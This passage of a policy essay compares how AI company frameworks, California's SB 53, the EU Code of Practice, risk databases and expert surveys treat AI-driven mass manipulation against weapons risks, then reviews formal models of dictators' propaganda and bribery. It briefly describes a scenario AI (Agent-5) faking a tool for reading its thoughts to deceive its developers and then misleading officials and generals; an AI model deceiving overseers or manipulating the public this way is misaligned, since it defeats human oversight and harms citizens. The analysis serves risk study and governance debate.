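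OpenAI gives two reasons for not having tiers for manipulation: it is a new area of risk research, and monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The first reason isn't enough, because OpenAI wrote three loss-of-control tiers even though it describes most of them as exploratory and says they may change substantially. It also includes nuclear weapons in a category with tiers, while admitting that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. OpenAI could have published rough tiers for manipulation with the same warning. The second reason is stronger, and the anonymous researcher also relies on it to defend the company.

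The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks from advanced AI. OpenAI therefore includes manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but does not track it as a risk in the framework that sets out its own priorities.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) applies the threshold to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model, the company has to make a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable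 level.

The threshold is still in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, though the company calls it exploratory. That version also introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme dangers sooner. CBRN weapons, AI research and misalignment each have one, but manipulation and cyberattack do not.

Google DeepMind recommends the same security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against costlier security for manipulation because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. This argument is fair for a foreign influence campaign that journalists can expose. It is much weaker when the manipulator is the country's own ruler, because people can use the extra time only if they notice the harm and are still free to respond. The main social defenses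 are a free press, courts and opposition parties, and a ruler who wants lasting control will try to weaken them.

The wording of the threshold also leaves gaps. It covers beliefs that change "over the course of interactions with the model," which suggests a person talking to a chatbot. If a ministry uses a model to write thousands of news stories, the readers may never interact with the model. Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse by "threat actors," and it isn't clear that an elected government using its own press office would count as one.

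Anthropic defines catastrophe more broadly than the others but has no threshold for persuasion. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July, defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems." A permanent dictatorship that ruled by consent could fit that description. But the policy's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in important fields. Cyberattack has no threshold of its own either, so a missing threshold doesn't show that Anthropic considers a danger minor. The company says its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns.

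Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offense, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework. European rules are the most likely reason, since California's law doesn't require companies to assess manipulation.

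| Document | Written as | Weapons and cyberattack | Manipulation of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Company policy | Tracked | Removed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Legal compliance | Three tiers each | Listed, no tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Company policy | Thresholds for both, plus a lower level for CBRN | One exploratory threshold |
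| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Company policy | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, none for cyberattack | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (as described in July 2026) | Legal compliance | Listed | Listed |

Google DeepMind is unusual in including manipulation in its main policy. Of the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only Google DeepMind's and the chipmaker NVIDIA's listed it. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

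The policies more fully address AI systems that deceive their own developers. The misalignment row of Anthropic's policy covers systems that could manipulate how the company trains their successors, or the evidence it uses to judge their safety. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does this by supplying a fake tool for reading its thoughts. Staff who followed Anthropic's policy would be looking for that kind of deception, but the policy has no comparable threshold for winning over officials and the public, which Agent-5 then spends years doing.

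### What California law counts

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents to the state. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines what companies have to look for. AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

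Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and the model would play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people," or in property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm has to come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
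- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a president's staff use a frontier model for eight years to write personal messages to every voter, run friendly news sites and identify critics who would keep quiet in exchange for a job. Elections continue, but the president's party always wins them, and most people sincerely approve. Nobody dies or loses property, so the harm falls below both numerical thresholds. There is also no single incident, the model builds no weapon, and it does what its supervisors tell it. If the campaign reached 300 million people instead of 3 million, the harm would be much worse but no closer to meeting the definition. If the staff kept within the law, the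 harm would also be excluded under a separate rule for risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

That exclusion also matters for the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the president uses existing legal powers to concentrate AI in one project under a small committee. If the committee then kept power forever by lawful and popular means, the outcome would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

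Deaths alone don't satisfy the definition either. Suppose a political movement uses a model to convince people that a vaccine is poisonous, and 5,000 of them die over a winter. That is a hundred times the number in the statute, but the deaths result from thousands of separate decisions over several months, which a court might not accept as a single incident. The definition also requires the model to do one of the things on a list, and lying about a vaccine isn't on it.

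Some persuasion does count. The list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense," so an unsupervised model that talked investors out of $2 billion in one scheme could meet the definition. Companies also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the behavior shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Agent-5's fake tool would probably qualify, but OpenBrain's 15 days to report it would have started only when someone discovered the fake.

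Changing the number of casualties the law requires wouldn't make much difference. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, set the threshold at more than 100 people, and legislators later halved it. Even a threshold of one would not have covered the president's eight years of messages. To include that case, legislators would have had to add another kind of harm, such as the loss of a real chance to vote a government out.

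SB 53 also makes it easier to update which companies it covers than which harms it covers. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but no agency has to regularly review the definition of "catastrophic risk." The legislature can still amend that definition.

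There are good reasons for such a narrow law. SB 53 is mainly about transparency, and the legislature said it wanted targeted measures that would balance AI's benefits against its risks. Its findings cite hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of those risks. Other laws govern elections, advertising and fraud. If a state required AI companies to report threats to democracy, an official would have to decide which political messages are threats, and a ruler could abuse that power. The narrow definition is a problem mainly if companies and researchers treat it as a full account of what could go badly wrong.

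New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In October 2025, when it was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described its liability standard as narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Harm from a weapon would have met that standard more easily than harm from a campaign of persuasion. Investigators can often trace a pathogen to its maker and the help that person received, but an election result has so many causes that a developer could nearly always blame another one.

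### What the European Code counts

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of complying with the EU AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that signatories always have to assess, alongside cyber offense, CBRN weapons and loss of control. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based on the Code, describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers," and mentions persuasion, deception and personalized targeting as methods. Manipulation doesn't have to cause deaths to fit this description. The president's messages to voters could count if they distorted people's beliefs, and so could Agent-5's slanted advice to generals.

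OpenAI's version is narrower. It refers to the strategic distortion of human behavior, with examples such as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. It covers beliefs only as part of public opinion and does not mention high-stakes decision-makers. A model that quietly misled ten generals would fit OpenAI's wording less easily than METR's, although *AI 2027* suggests that misleading them might matter more than misleading ten million voters.

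None of these definitions clearly covers co-optation. In the example, the president's staff also use the model to find critics who would accept a job in return for silence. The critics may fully understand the offer when they accept it, so the model has not distorted anyone's beliefs. Pensions that people expect to lose if the government falls would be hard to classify for the same reason. The European rules require companies to consider part of engineered consent, but companies can leave out co-optation, which many dictators rely on.

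A company can name a risk without testing for it. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. OpenAI's paragraph on manipulation doesn't appear to meet this requirement. However, OpenAI calls the published document a summary of its framework under the Code, so the full version may contain unpublished tiers.

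According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. An omission from early company policies could therefore spread into law. With manipulation, the influence seems to have gone the other way, since OpenAI added it to its compliance document after the Code named it. This was a gain for people who worry about engineered consent, but so far it has mostly meant that manipulation is listed as a risk.

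### Why companies and lawmakers prefer what they can count

Deaths and property damage are convenient legal tests. A developer can estimate whether a model might help someone kill more than 50 people, and a regulator can later check how many died. But there is no agreed unit for measuring lost political choice. People disagree about whether a popular government won its support fairly, and many judge that by whether they like the government.

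But lawmakers can name a risk without attaching a casualty figure, as the Code does. They are also willing to count harms other than deaths, as with SB 53's $1 billion figure, although money is much easier to count than freedom. They could also refer to events that outsiders can check, such as a canceled election or the closure of independent newspapers. This would still miss a ruler who left elections and newspapers in place and won by managing public opinion.

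A better argument for the emphasis on weapons is that weapons capabilities are easier to test before release, because they depend mostly on the model. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, covers models that give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers can test much of that without releasing anything dangerous. The damage from persuasion depends more on who uses the model, how many people they reach and whether anyone can answer back. The same model might help a health service explain a vaccine or a ministry hide an epidemic.

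Google DeepMind (2026) has shown that researchers can measure at least part of this. In a study published in March, they recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison without AI or to one of two conditions in which an AI tried to steer them, either explicitly or not. They then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behavior. They tested both whether manipulation worked and how prone the model was to attempt it. A Google DeepMind representative had already told Axios that the company had built tests with human participants for the new threshold (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI's earlier assessments also suggest that some testing before release is possible.

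A company could use such experiments to define tiers. The lowest tier might cover models that persuade no better than an ordinary leaflet. The middle tier might cover models that persuade people better than professional campaigners do in conversation, with effects that last for months. The top tier might cover models that can plan and run a campaign across many platforms by themselves, adjusting their messages as opinion changes. Testing for the middle tier would require a study that followed people for months. These tiers are rough, but no vaguer than some of the loss-of-control tiers that OpenAI has published.

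The anonymous researcher would still have a point, because these tests measure persuasive ability and not political catastrophe. If a chatbot changes someone's mind about a policy in an experiment, researchers still don't know what would happen if one ruler controlled every chatbot in a country for ten years. Tests for weapons have a similar gap, since a model that helps a novice in a laboratory may not help a terrorist in a garage. But researchers understand the steps from laboratory help to a pathogen attack better than the steps from a changed opinion to permanent rule.

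This is an argument about effectiveness, the *e* in the earlier calculation. It could justify spending more on weapons tests than on persuasion tests, but not skipping persuasion tests altogether, especially if a fairly cheap experiment would show whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last one.

Persuasion also has many lawful uses. Teachers, advertisers, doctors and candidates for office try to change people's minds. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A company that blocked persuasive writing would block a lot of good work, whereas hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help releasing a nerve agent.

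Cyber offense has the same problem, since security staff look for the same flaws as attackers, yet it still gets three tiers. Anthropic deals with this by restricting some activities and letting cybersecurity professionals apply for access. That approach would be harder for persuasion, because a company can verify that a tester has permission to attack a network but can't easily verify that a political campaign is honest. This difficulty calls for care with the safeguards that follow a threshold, but it doesn't justify failing to test whether a model has reached one.

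The last argument is that companies can watch for manipulation once people are using the model. An influence campaign usually needs many messages over a long time, so a developer may see the pattern and close the accounts before much harm is done. OpenAI says system-level measures of this kind are the best way to address many manipulation risks. That is probably right for a covert campaign run by paying customers, where the developer would learn more from real use than from a laboratory test.

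Monitoring works much less well against the rulers who matter most here. A government can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it on its own computers, where the developer sees nothing. Tests before release matter most for these models because the developer can't take them back. If a government is a customer using a model in a classified system, the developer may see little and may not dare to cut off the government's access. A company can test and monitor for the same kinds of misuse, as OpenAI does.

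A developer's own leaders could manipulate the public, and they would also control the monitoring. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, all developers show that even malicious insiders can't use it to cause catastrophic harm. It says this will probably require controls that bind the chief executive too. Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. Google DeepMind currently considers background checks, access restrictions and other basic controls enough to deal with insider misuse in the areas it tracks, including manipulation. Those controls may stop a rogue employee, but they are a weak defense against leaders who decide who gets access.

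## What risk catalogues and expert surveys emphasize

Ten scenarios and a few company policies are too small a sample to show what the whole field worries about. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers, companies and governments have listed, is larger, and weapons appear in it only slightly more often than propaganda. Experts who answered a 2025 survey also rated weapons and concentrated power almost equally. The imbalance toward violence returns when forecasters define a catastrophe by how many people it kills.

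### Near parity in the lists

For the database described in *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) looked for documents that classify AI risks in general and left out those that dealt with a single category. Searches and expert advice produced 17,288 articles. The team screened 7,945 of them with software that learns which articles look relevant, and stopped when the other 9,343 seemed unlikely to add anything. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later suggested another 122 documents, 31 of which qualified, so the current version draws on 74.

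The team then copied out every category and subcategory of risk, 1,725 in all. They revised an existing classification until it fitted these entries, ending up with 24 types of risk. They could place 1,506 of the entries. The rest lacked detail or didn't describe a risk.

In the April 2025 version, which covered 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues found that 57% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, while 51% mentioned disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, a difference of about four documents. Power centralization appeared in 41% and loss of human agency in 33%. Nine more documents were added to the database that December, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), which can't have changed any of these shares by more than about eight percentage points.

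None of the four labels matches kinetic harm or engineered consent exactly. "Influence at scale" combines propaganda, which aims at consent, with surveillance and censorship, which often serve targeted repression. "Power centralization" includes the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so a paper about a technology monopoly counts the same as one about a coup. "Loss of human agency" covers gradual disempowerment, but also individuals who let a chatbot make their life decisions. Co-optation has no label. The nearest is overreliance, which covers dependence on an AI system rather than on a ruler who hands out benefits.

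The repository also excludes documents about a single risk, such as a report on engineered pandemics or one on AI-assisted coups. Much writing about catastrophe is of this kind, so the repository shows which risks people include when they try to list them all, not which ones they choose to write about at length.

### What laws cover and what has gone wrong so far

Concentrated power gets much less attention in government documents. Researchers at MIT, working with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents in AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies, against the same 24 types of risk. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* announced the results in April 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists power centralization among the five least covered risks, along with AI welfare, environmental harm, the devaluation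 of human work, and risks from many AI systems interacting.

This looks like strong support for the view that people neglect political control, but violence doesn't get the attention instead. The most covered risks include security flaws in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Neither weapons nor influence at scale is among the five most covered or five least covered risks. On this evidence, lawmakers pay less attention to concentrated power than to ordinary product safety.

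The language model tended to rate a document as covering a risk whenever the text used governance vocabulary, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* advises disregarding the high score for "governance failure" because the model misinterpreted the term. This tendency to overrate coverage makes low scores more believable, provided that it was about equal across risks. The sample is a bigger problem. Most of the documents are American, many of them federal proposals, so they provide little evidence about other countries. An archive of AI policy will also miss older laws on elections, monopolies and the separation of powers, which are a democracy's main protection against concentrated power, whether or not AI is involved.

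Unlike the catastrophe scenarios, records of actual harm contain more manipulation than violence. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI systems causing harm, has automatically sorted nearly 1,000 incidents by the MIT classification. It files 193 under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and 84 under influence at scale. The broader group for malicious use contains 283 incidents, which leaves 6 for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. But these counts don't reflect severity, since a pathogen release that killed a million people would count as one incident, the same as a fake video of a mayor.

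### What experts fear

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, manipulation worried AI researchers more than weapons did. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked people who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations and for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses. These answers don't separate likelihood from severity. A researcher may be concerned about deepfakes because they are already common and about engineered viruses because one could kill millions.

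*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons and could change their own. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody took new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and other organizations.

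| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | 21% | 18% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts naming it among their top three worries | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The three-point gap in the second row is well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

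The result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The top level of the scale included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in." The level below grouped up to a million deaths with the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these equivalences are rough, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, two risks with similar probabilities have very different expected losses, and power centralization could be much more serious than the other. This weighting is the same moral judgment that moved the threshold from 4.8 to 10.8 in the invented example at the start.

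Experts rated power centralization as a broad category that includes the unfair sharing of benefits, so an expert who gave it a high score may have been thinking of $100 billion in economic damage without a dictator. The published averages don't separate these two concerns.

The survey also provides a rough check on effectiveness, the *e* in that example. The example's 4-to-1 split of attention required work on violence to be 4.8 times as effective as work on the other risk, but the experts estimated that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe by about two-fifths for both. This is weak evidence, because nobody specified the precautions or what they would cost. A two-fifths reduction might take a few rules on DNA orders in one case and a reform of the whole economy in the other.

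The absolute numbers are even less reliable. Even with precautions in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These risks included exposure to toxic content, although one participant commented that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Participants had to spread 100 points over five boxes, and it seems more likely that they put a few in each than that they had worked out how toxic content might kill a million people. They may also have been unusually worried, since some nominated themselves, only 20% of the experts whose invitations the team could track completed the survey, and people rated the risks they specialized in.

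The question about top worries avoids the last of these problems, because every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose three. Weapons came first, followed by power centralization, then disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied at 21.6%. The list favored weapons because it combined bombs, pathogens and hacking into one risk, while experts worried about managed opinion had to choose among several. The gap of a few points between first and fourth place might disappear if the categories were equally broad.

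"False or misleading information" received one of the five highest severity ratings, 3.44, but the definition given to the experts covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice. A ministry's propaganda campaign would fall under disinformation and influence, which didn't make the top five for severity.

### When only deaths count

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a stricter definition of catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. Experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. Under this definition, a worldwide dictatorship that kept everyone alive would not count as a catastrophe, however long it lasted.

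Changing the definition can greatly change the estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that estimates from this kind of tournament ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below the 5% to 22% in their own survey. Some of that difference comes from the tournaments' higher threshold for deaths, and some from who was asked, since specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

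Like lawmakers, the tournament's organizers had a practical reason to count deaths. Judges have to be able to check the answer to a forecasting question, and in 2030 they can't check whether a dictatorship is permanent. Forecasters could still predict signs of lasting control, such as whether any ruling party in a large country will lose an election in the next ten years. But a tournament about extinction and mass death leaves out such questions, so readers who treat its results as a ranking of all AI dangers will miss the ones that don't kill.

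The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote for a large group of governments, is closer to the broad lists. Its chapter on risks has three parts: malicious use (crime using AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and systemic risks (effects on jobs and human autonomy). Manipulation gets its own section, as do biological and chemical risks. None of the chapter's eight sections is devoted to a small group using AI to take or keep political power.

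### Why the counts disagree

A broad list of AI risks can look balanced even when every text about the worst cases is about weapons, because most entries about influence describe something short of catastrophe. Suppose ten documents each list two dangers: a terrorist who makes a pathogen with help from AI, and fake videos in an election. Together they mention violence ten times and influence ten times. If we count only the dangers that could plausibly kill a million people, then without anyone changing their views, only the ten mentions of violence remain.

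If the editor instead tested whether people could ever recover from the harm, some of the influence entries would come back, but only those about permanent control. A fake video in one election would still fail. So the near parity in the MIT database doesn't show that writers take the possibility of permanent rule by consent as seriously as that of a pandemic. Many of the documents in the 51% may not discuss permanent rule at all.

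Counting mentions has other weaknesses. A passing reference counts as much as a chapter, and a student's preprint as much as a government report. People who draw up general lists want them to be complete, so they include dangers they think are minor. New topics score low at first, even if they are important. AI welfare appears in 3% of the documents and risks from interacting AI systems in 7%, according to Slattery and colleagues. What experts say worries them is also a poor guide to severity. In the 2025 survey, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth when specialists rated how much harm it would do.

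*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that work on AI safety concentrates on the behavior of individual models and on loss of control, and that this "overlooks the sociopolitical risks." By these it means threats to a society's ability to work out what it wants and get its institutions to do it. If the claim is about which risks people list, it is hard to reconcile with a database in which half the documents mention influence at scale.

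A month later they published a more careful version, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, which presents the group's work as a complement to existing research and argues that current safety frameworks are "not designed to capture" damage to institutions. The group's best example is a government agency that has to read public comments on a new rule. If people use AI to send it a million polite, relevant comments, the agency can no longer tell what the public thinks or how strongly people feel. Each comment is harmless on its own, so a company that tested the model one answer at a time would find nothing wrong.

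This is a better argument, and a count of mentions can't refute it, because a document can name a danger without offering any way to detect it, as company frameworks already do with manipulation. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support the charge by describing the literature rather than measuring it, and several of the seven dangers they analyze have little to do with engineered consent. The flood of comments and the narrowing of public debate when millions of people consult similar chatbots can both happen without anyone planning them, so they belong with gradual disempowerment. The danger closest to engineered consent is concentrated power, and their account of it resembles the argument by Kulveit and colleagues about lost leverage. For research, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mainly propose simulating institutions under this kind of pressure before real ones face it, which would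 give political risks something like the tests that companies already run for weapons.

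## Formal models of why rulers choose force or persuasion

Economists and political scientists have used formal models to try to explain why a ruler who could use either force or persuasion would choose one over the other. Surveys of what experts fear don't explain this. In a formal model, the modeler specifies who is involved, what each of them wants and knows, and the drawbacks of each option, then works out mathematically what they would do if they all pursued their own interests. The math can prove that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in any real country.

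### Buying loyalty

In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, Wintrobe (1990) modeled a dictator who buys power both by repressing people and by handing out benefits to win their loyalty. The dictator spends each additional dollar on whichever adds more power.

Wintrobe compared two extreme types of dictator. A "tinpot" wants palaces and Swiss bank accounts and seeks only enough power to stay in office, while a "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as possible. If the economy shrinks and people become less loyal, the tinpot no longer has enough power to be safe and increases repression to make up the difference. The totalitarian reduces repression, having lost some of the loyalty that made harsh repression sustainable.

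Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed*, a review of Wintrobe's later book, mentions the Shah of Iran, who Wintrobe thought made the classic tinpot error of relaxing repression as the economy worsened. If every contrary case counts as the dictator's mistake, though, no case can disprove the theory. A fair test would classify dictators before looking at what they did in a recession. If tinpots usually eased repression in bad times and stayed in power anyway, Wintrobe would be wrong.

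*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, argues that a ruler has to buy the loyalty of a "winning coalition," the people whose support is enough to keep the ruler in office. If a ruler has $100 million to spend, a coalition of 100 officers can get $1 million each. A coalition of 10 million voters would get only $10 each, so roads or clinics that everyone uses would win more of their support. Rulers therefore pay private rewards when their coalition is small and provide public goods when it is large.

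A ruler with a small coalition can control the people outside it by force, but even the most violent ruler needs the consent of those who carry out the violence. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, quotes David Hume's observation that a tyrant might drive ordinary subjects like animals but must have led his guards "like men, by their opinion."

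The coalition theory assumes that supporters follow whoever can reward them best. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew is hard for the theory to explain, because a dominant ruling group provided good public services and rapid growth. Many such cases would refute the theory, as would coalitions that regularly stayed, out of faith or ideology, with a leader who offered them less than a rival did.

### An incompetent ruler who passes for a competent one

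In these two theories, rulers buy support with money or services. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman 2015) adds deception and models informational autocracy mathematically. The ruler in the model is either competent or incompetent, and a good economic year is more likely under a competent one. A small elite knows which type is in office. The public doesn't know, but would overthrow a ruler it knew to be incompetent. It judges the ruler by its own living standards, state propaganda, and whatever the elite reports through independent media.

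The ruler can spend on propaganda, censorship, bribes to the elite, and police. All of this spending lowers the public's living standards, so a ruler who spends too much on deception exposes it.

An incompetent ruler can still survive with luck. In a good year, the ruler spends the surplus on deception and leaves people as well off as they would be under a competent ruler in a bad year. The public sees modest living standards and convincing propaganda in both cases, so it can't tell which kind of ruler it has. An incompetent ruler in a bad year has no surplus to spend and loses power.

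In an example with invented numbers, the ruler has a surplus of 10 to spend. Fully convincing propaganda would cost 10, and so would censoring every message from the elite. A ruler who doesn't bribe anyone does best by spending 5 on each. This gives a 50% chance that the propaganda convinces people and a 50% chance that no damaging message gets through, so the chance of survival is 25%. If bribing the elite to stay silent costs 4, the ruler can spend the other 6 on propaganda and have a 60% chance of survival. Bribery is better than censorship at any price below 7.5. Propaganda is worthless alone because the elite would expose it, so it complements both bribes and censorship, which are substitutes for each other.

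The elite's decisions also affect one another. When some groups refuse their bribes, the ruler moves that money into censorship and propaganda. Heavier censorship makes speaking out less useful for the remaining groups, but stronger propaganda makes it more useful, because the public is less likely to learn the truth any other way. If the effect of propaganda is larger, more groups defect until the whole elite is in opposition. Similar countries can therefore end up with different systems. Guriev and Treisman contrast Morocco, whose monarchy prefers patronage and barely restricts the internet, with Iran, which censors it heavily. Where both outcomes are possible, bribery gives the ruler better odds of staying in power, but a ruler whose elite has already defected may be stuck with censorship.

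As long as force isn't too cost-effective, the ruler uses it against the public only after the other methods have failed. Several things bring that point closer:

- The economy swings widely, or neighboring countries do much better. The public then suspects that the ruler has diverted a lot of money into deception and stops believing good news.
- Education enlarges the informed elite, so the ruler has more people to bribe or censor.
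- Opposition media become harder to block.
- Force becomes cheaper, which automation might bring about.

In moderately bad times, the ruler first spends relatively more on censorship and propaganda. Guriev and Treisman note that Turkey's growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012, while the number of jailed journalists rose from 4 to 49. They count the jailings as censorship, but jailing a journalist is also targeted repression.

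The model also doesn't show that persuasion generally works better than force. Force comes last because Guriev and Treisman assume it is expensive, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence for that assumption.

Guriev and Treisman's other main assumption is that the public knows less than the elite. Gallup polling gives this some support, since highly educated people tend to be more critical of authoritarian governments than their compatriots are. The model would fail if ordinary people privately thought as badly of the ruler as the elite did and still didn't revolt. Fear, or the difficulty of organizing, would then explain the ruler's survival better than deception. Guriev and Treisman deliberately leave the problem of organizing out of the model.

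### How the media can mislead people who reason correctly

Propaganda can work even on people who know that dictators lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a biased source can change what people do even when they know exactly how it is biased and draw the right conclusions. Their example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same calculation applies to a ruler and a public.

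Suppose the public thinks there is a 30% chance that the ruler is competent, and will support any ruler it thinks is at least 50% likely to be competent. The ruler chooses a media policy before anyone knows whether the ruler is competent, and the public knows the policy.

| Media policy | Competent ruler praised | Incompetent ruler praised | Public's belief after praise | Chance of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
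| Praise everyone | Always | Always | 30% | 0% |
| Tell the truth | Always | Never | 100% | 30% |
| Mix truth and lies | Always | 3/7 of the time | 50% | 60% |

To see where the last row comes from, imagine 100 rulers, of whom 30 are competent. The media praise all 30. They also praise 3/7 of the 70 incompetent ones, which is another 30. Of the 60 rulers who get praise, exactly half are competent, so the public is right to put the chance at 50% and supports all of them. Written as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, this is

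0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

When the media criticize a ruler, the public knows for certain that the ruler is incompetent. The public's average belief that the ruler is competent is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, which correct reasoning requires because 30% was its starting belief. Honest media would make the public certain that a competent ruler is competent, but support requires only 50% belief. Under the mixed policy, the media can therefore also praise 30 incompetent rulers in every 100 without losing the public's support for those they praise. In this kind of example, the highest possible chance of support is the starting belief divided by the belief needed for support, here 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%.

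The 60% is the chance that the whole public supports the ruler, not the share of citizens who do, because everyone starts with the same belief and hears the same news. In the other 40% of cases, the ruler's own media condemn the ruler and nobody supports him or her.

The result is weakest in its assumption that the ruler sticks to the policy, since an incompetent ruler who is about to be condemned would want to interfere with the news. Gitmez and Sonin (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, defend this assumption on the grounds that dictators control the news through laws, censorship offices and appointed editors whose leanings they know, rather than by editing it in real time.

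A ruler can interfere with the media a little without losing support. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a leader who can sometimes dictate an official report. Suppose our ruler can override the editors 30% of the time. Overrides then produce praise for 21 of the 70 incompetent rulers, so the editors can praise only 9 more before the total passes 30 and praise stops being believable. If the editors are strict enough to stay within that limit, the chance of support stays at 60%. But if the ruler can override them more than 3/7 of the time, praise is never believable, so the media can't persuade anyone and support drops to zero.

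A free newspaper reduces the ruler's chance of support only if it exposes more than 40 of the 70 incompetent rulers. If it exposes 35, its silence about the other 35 counts in their favor. State media can then praise 30 of those 35, and the chance of support is still 60%.

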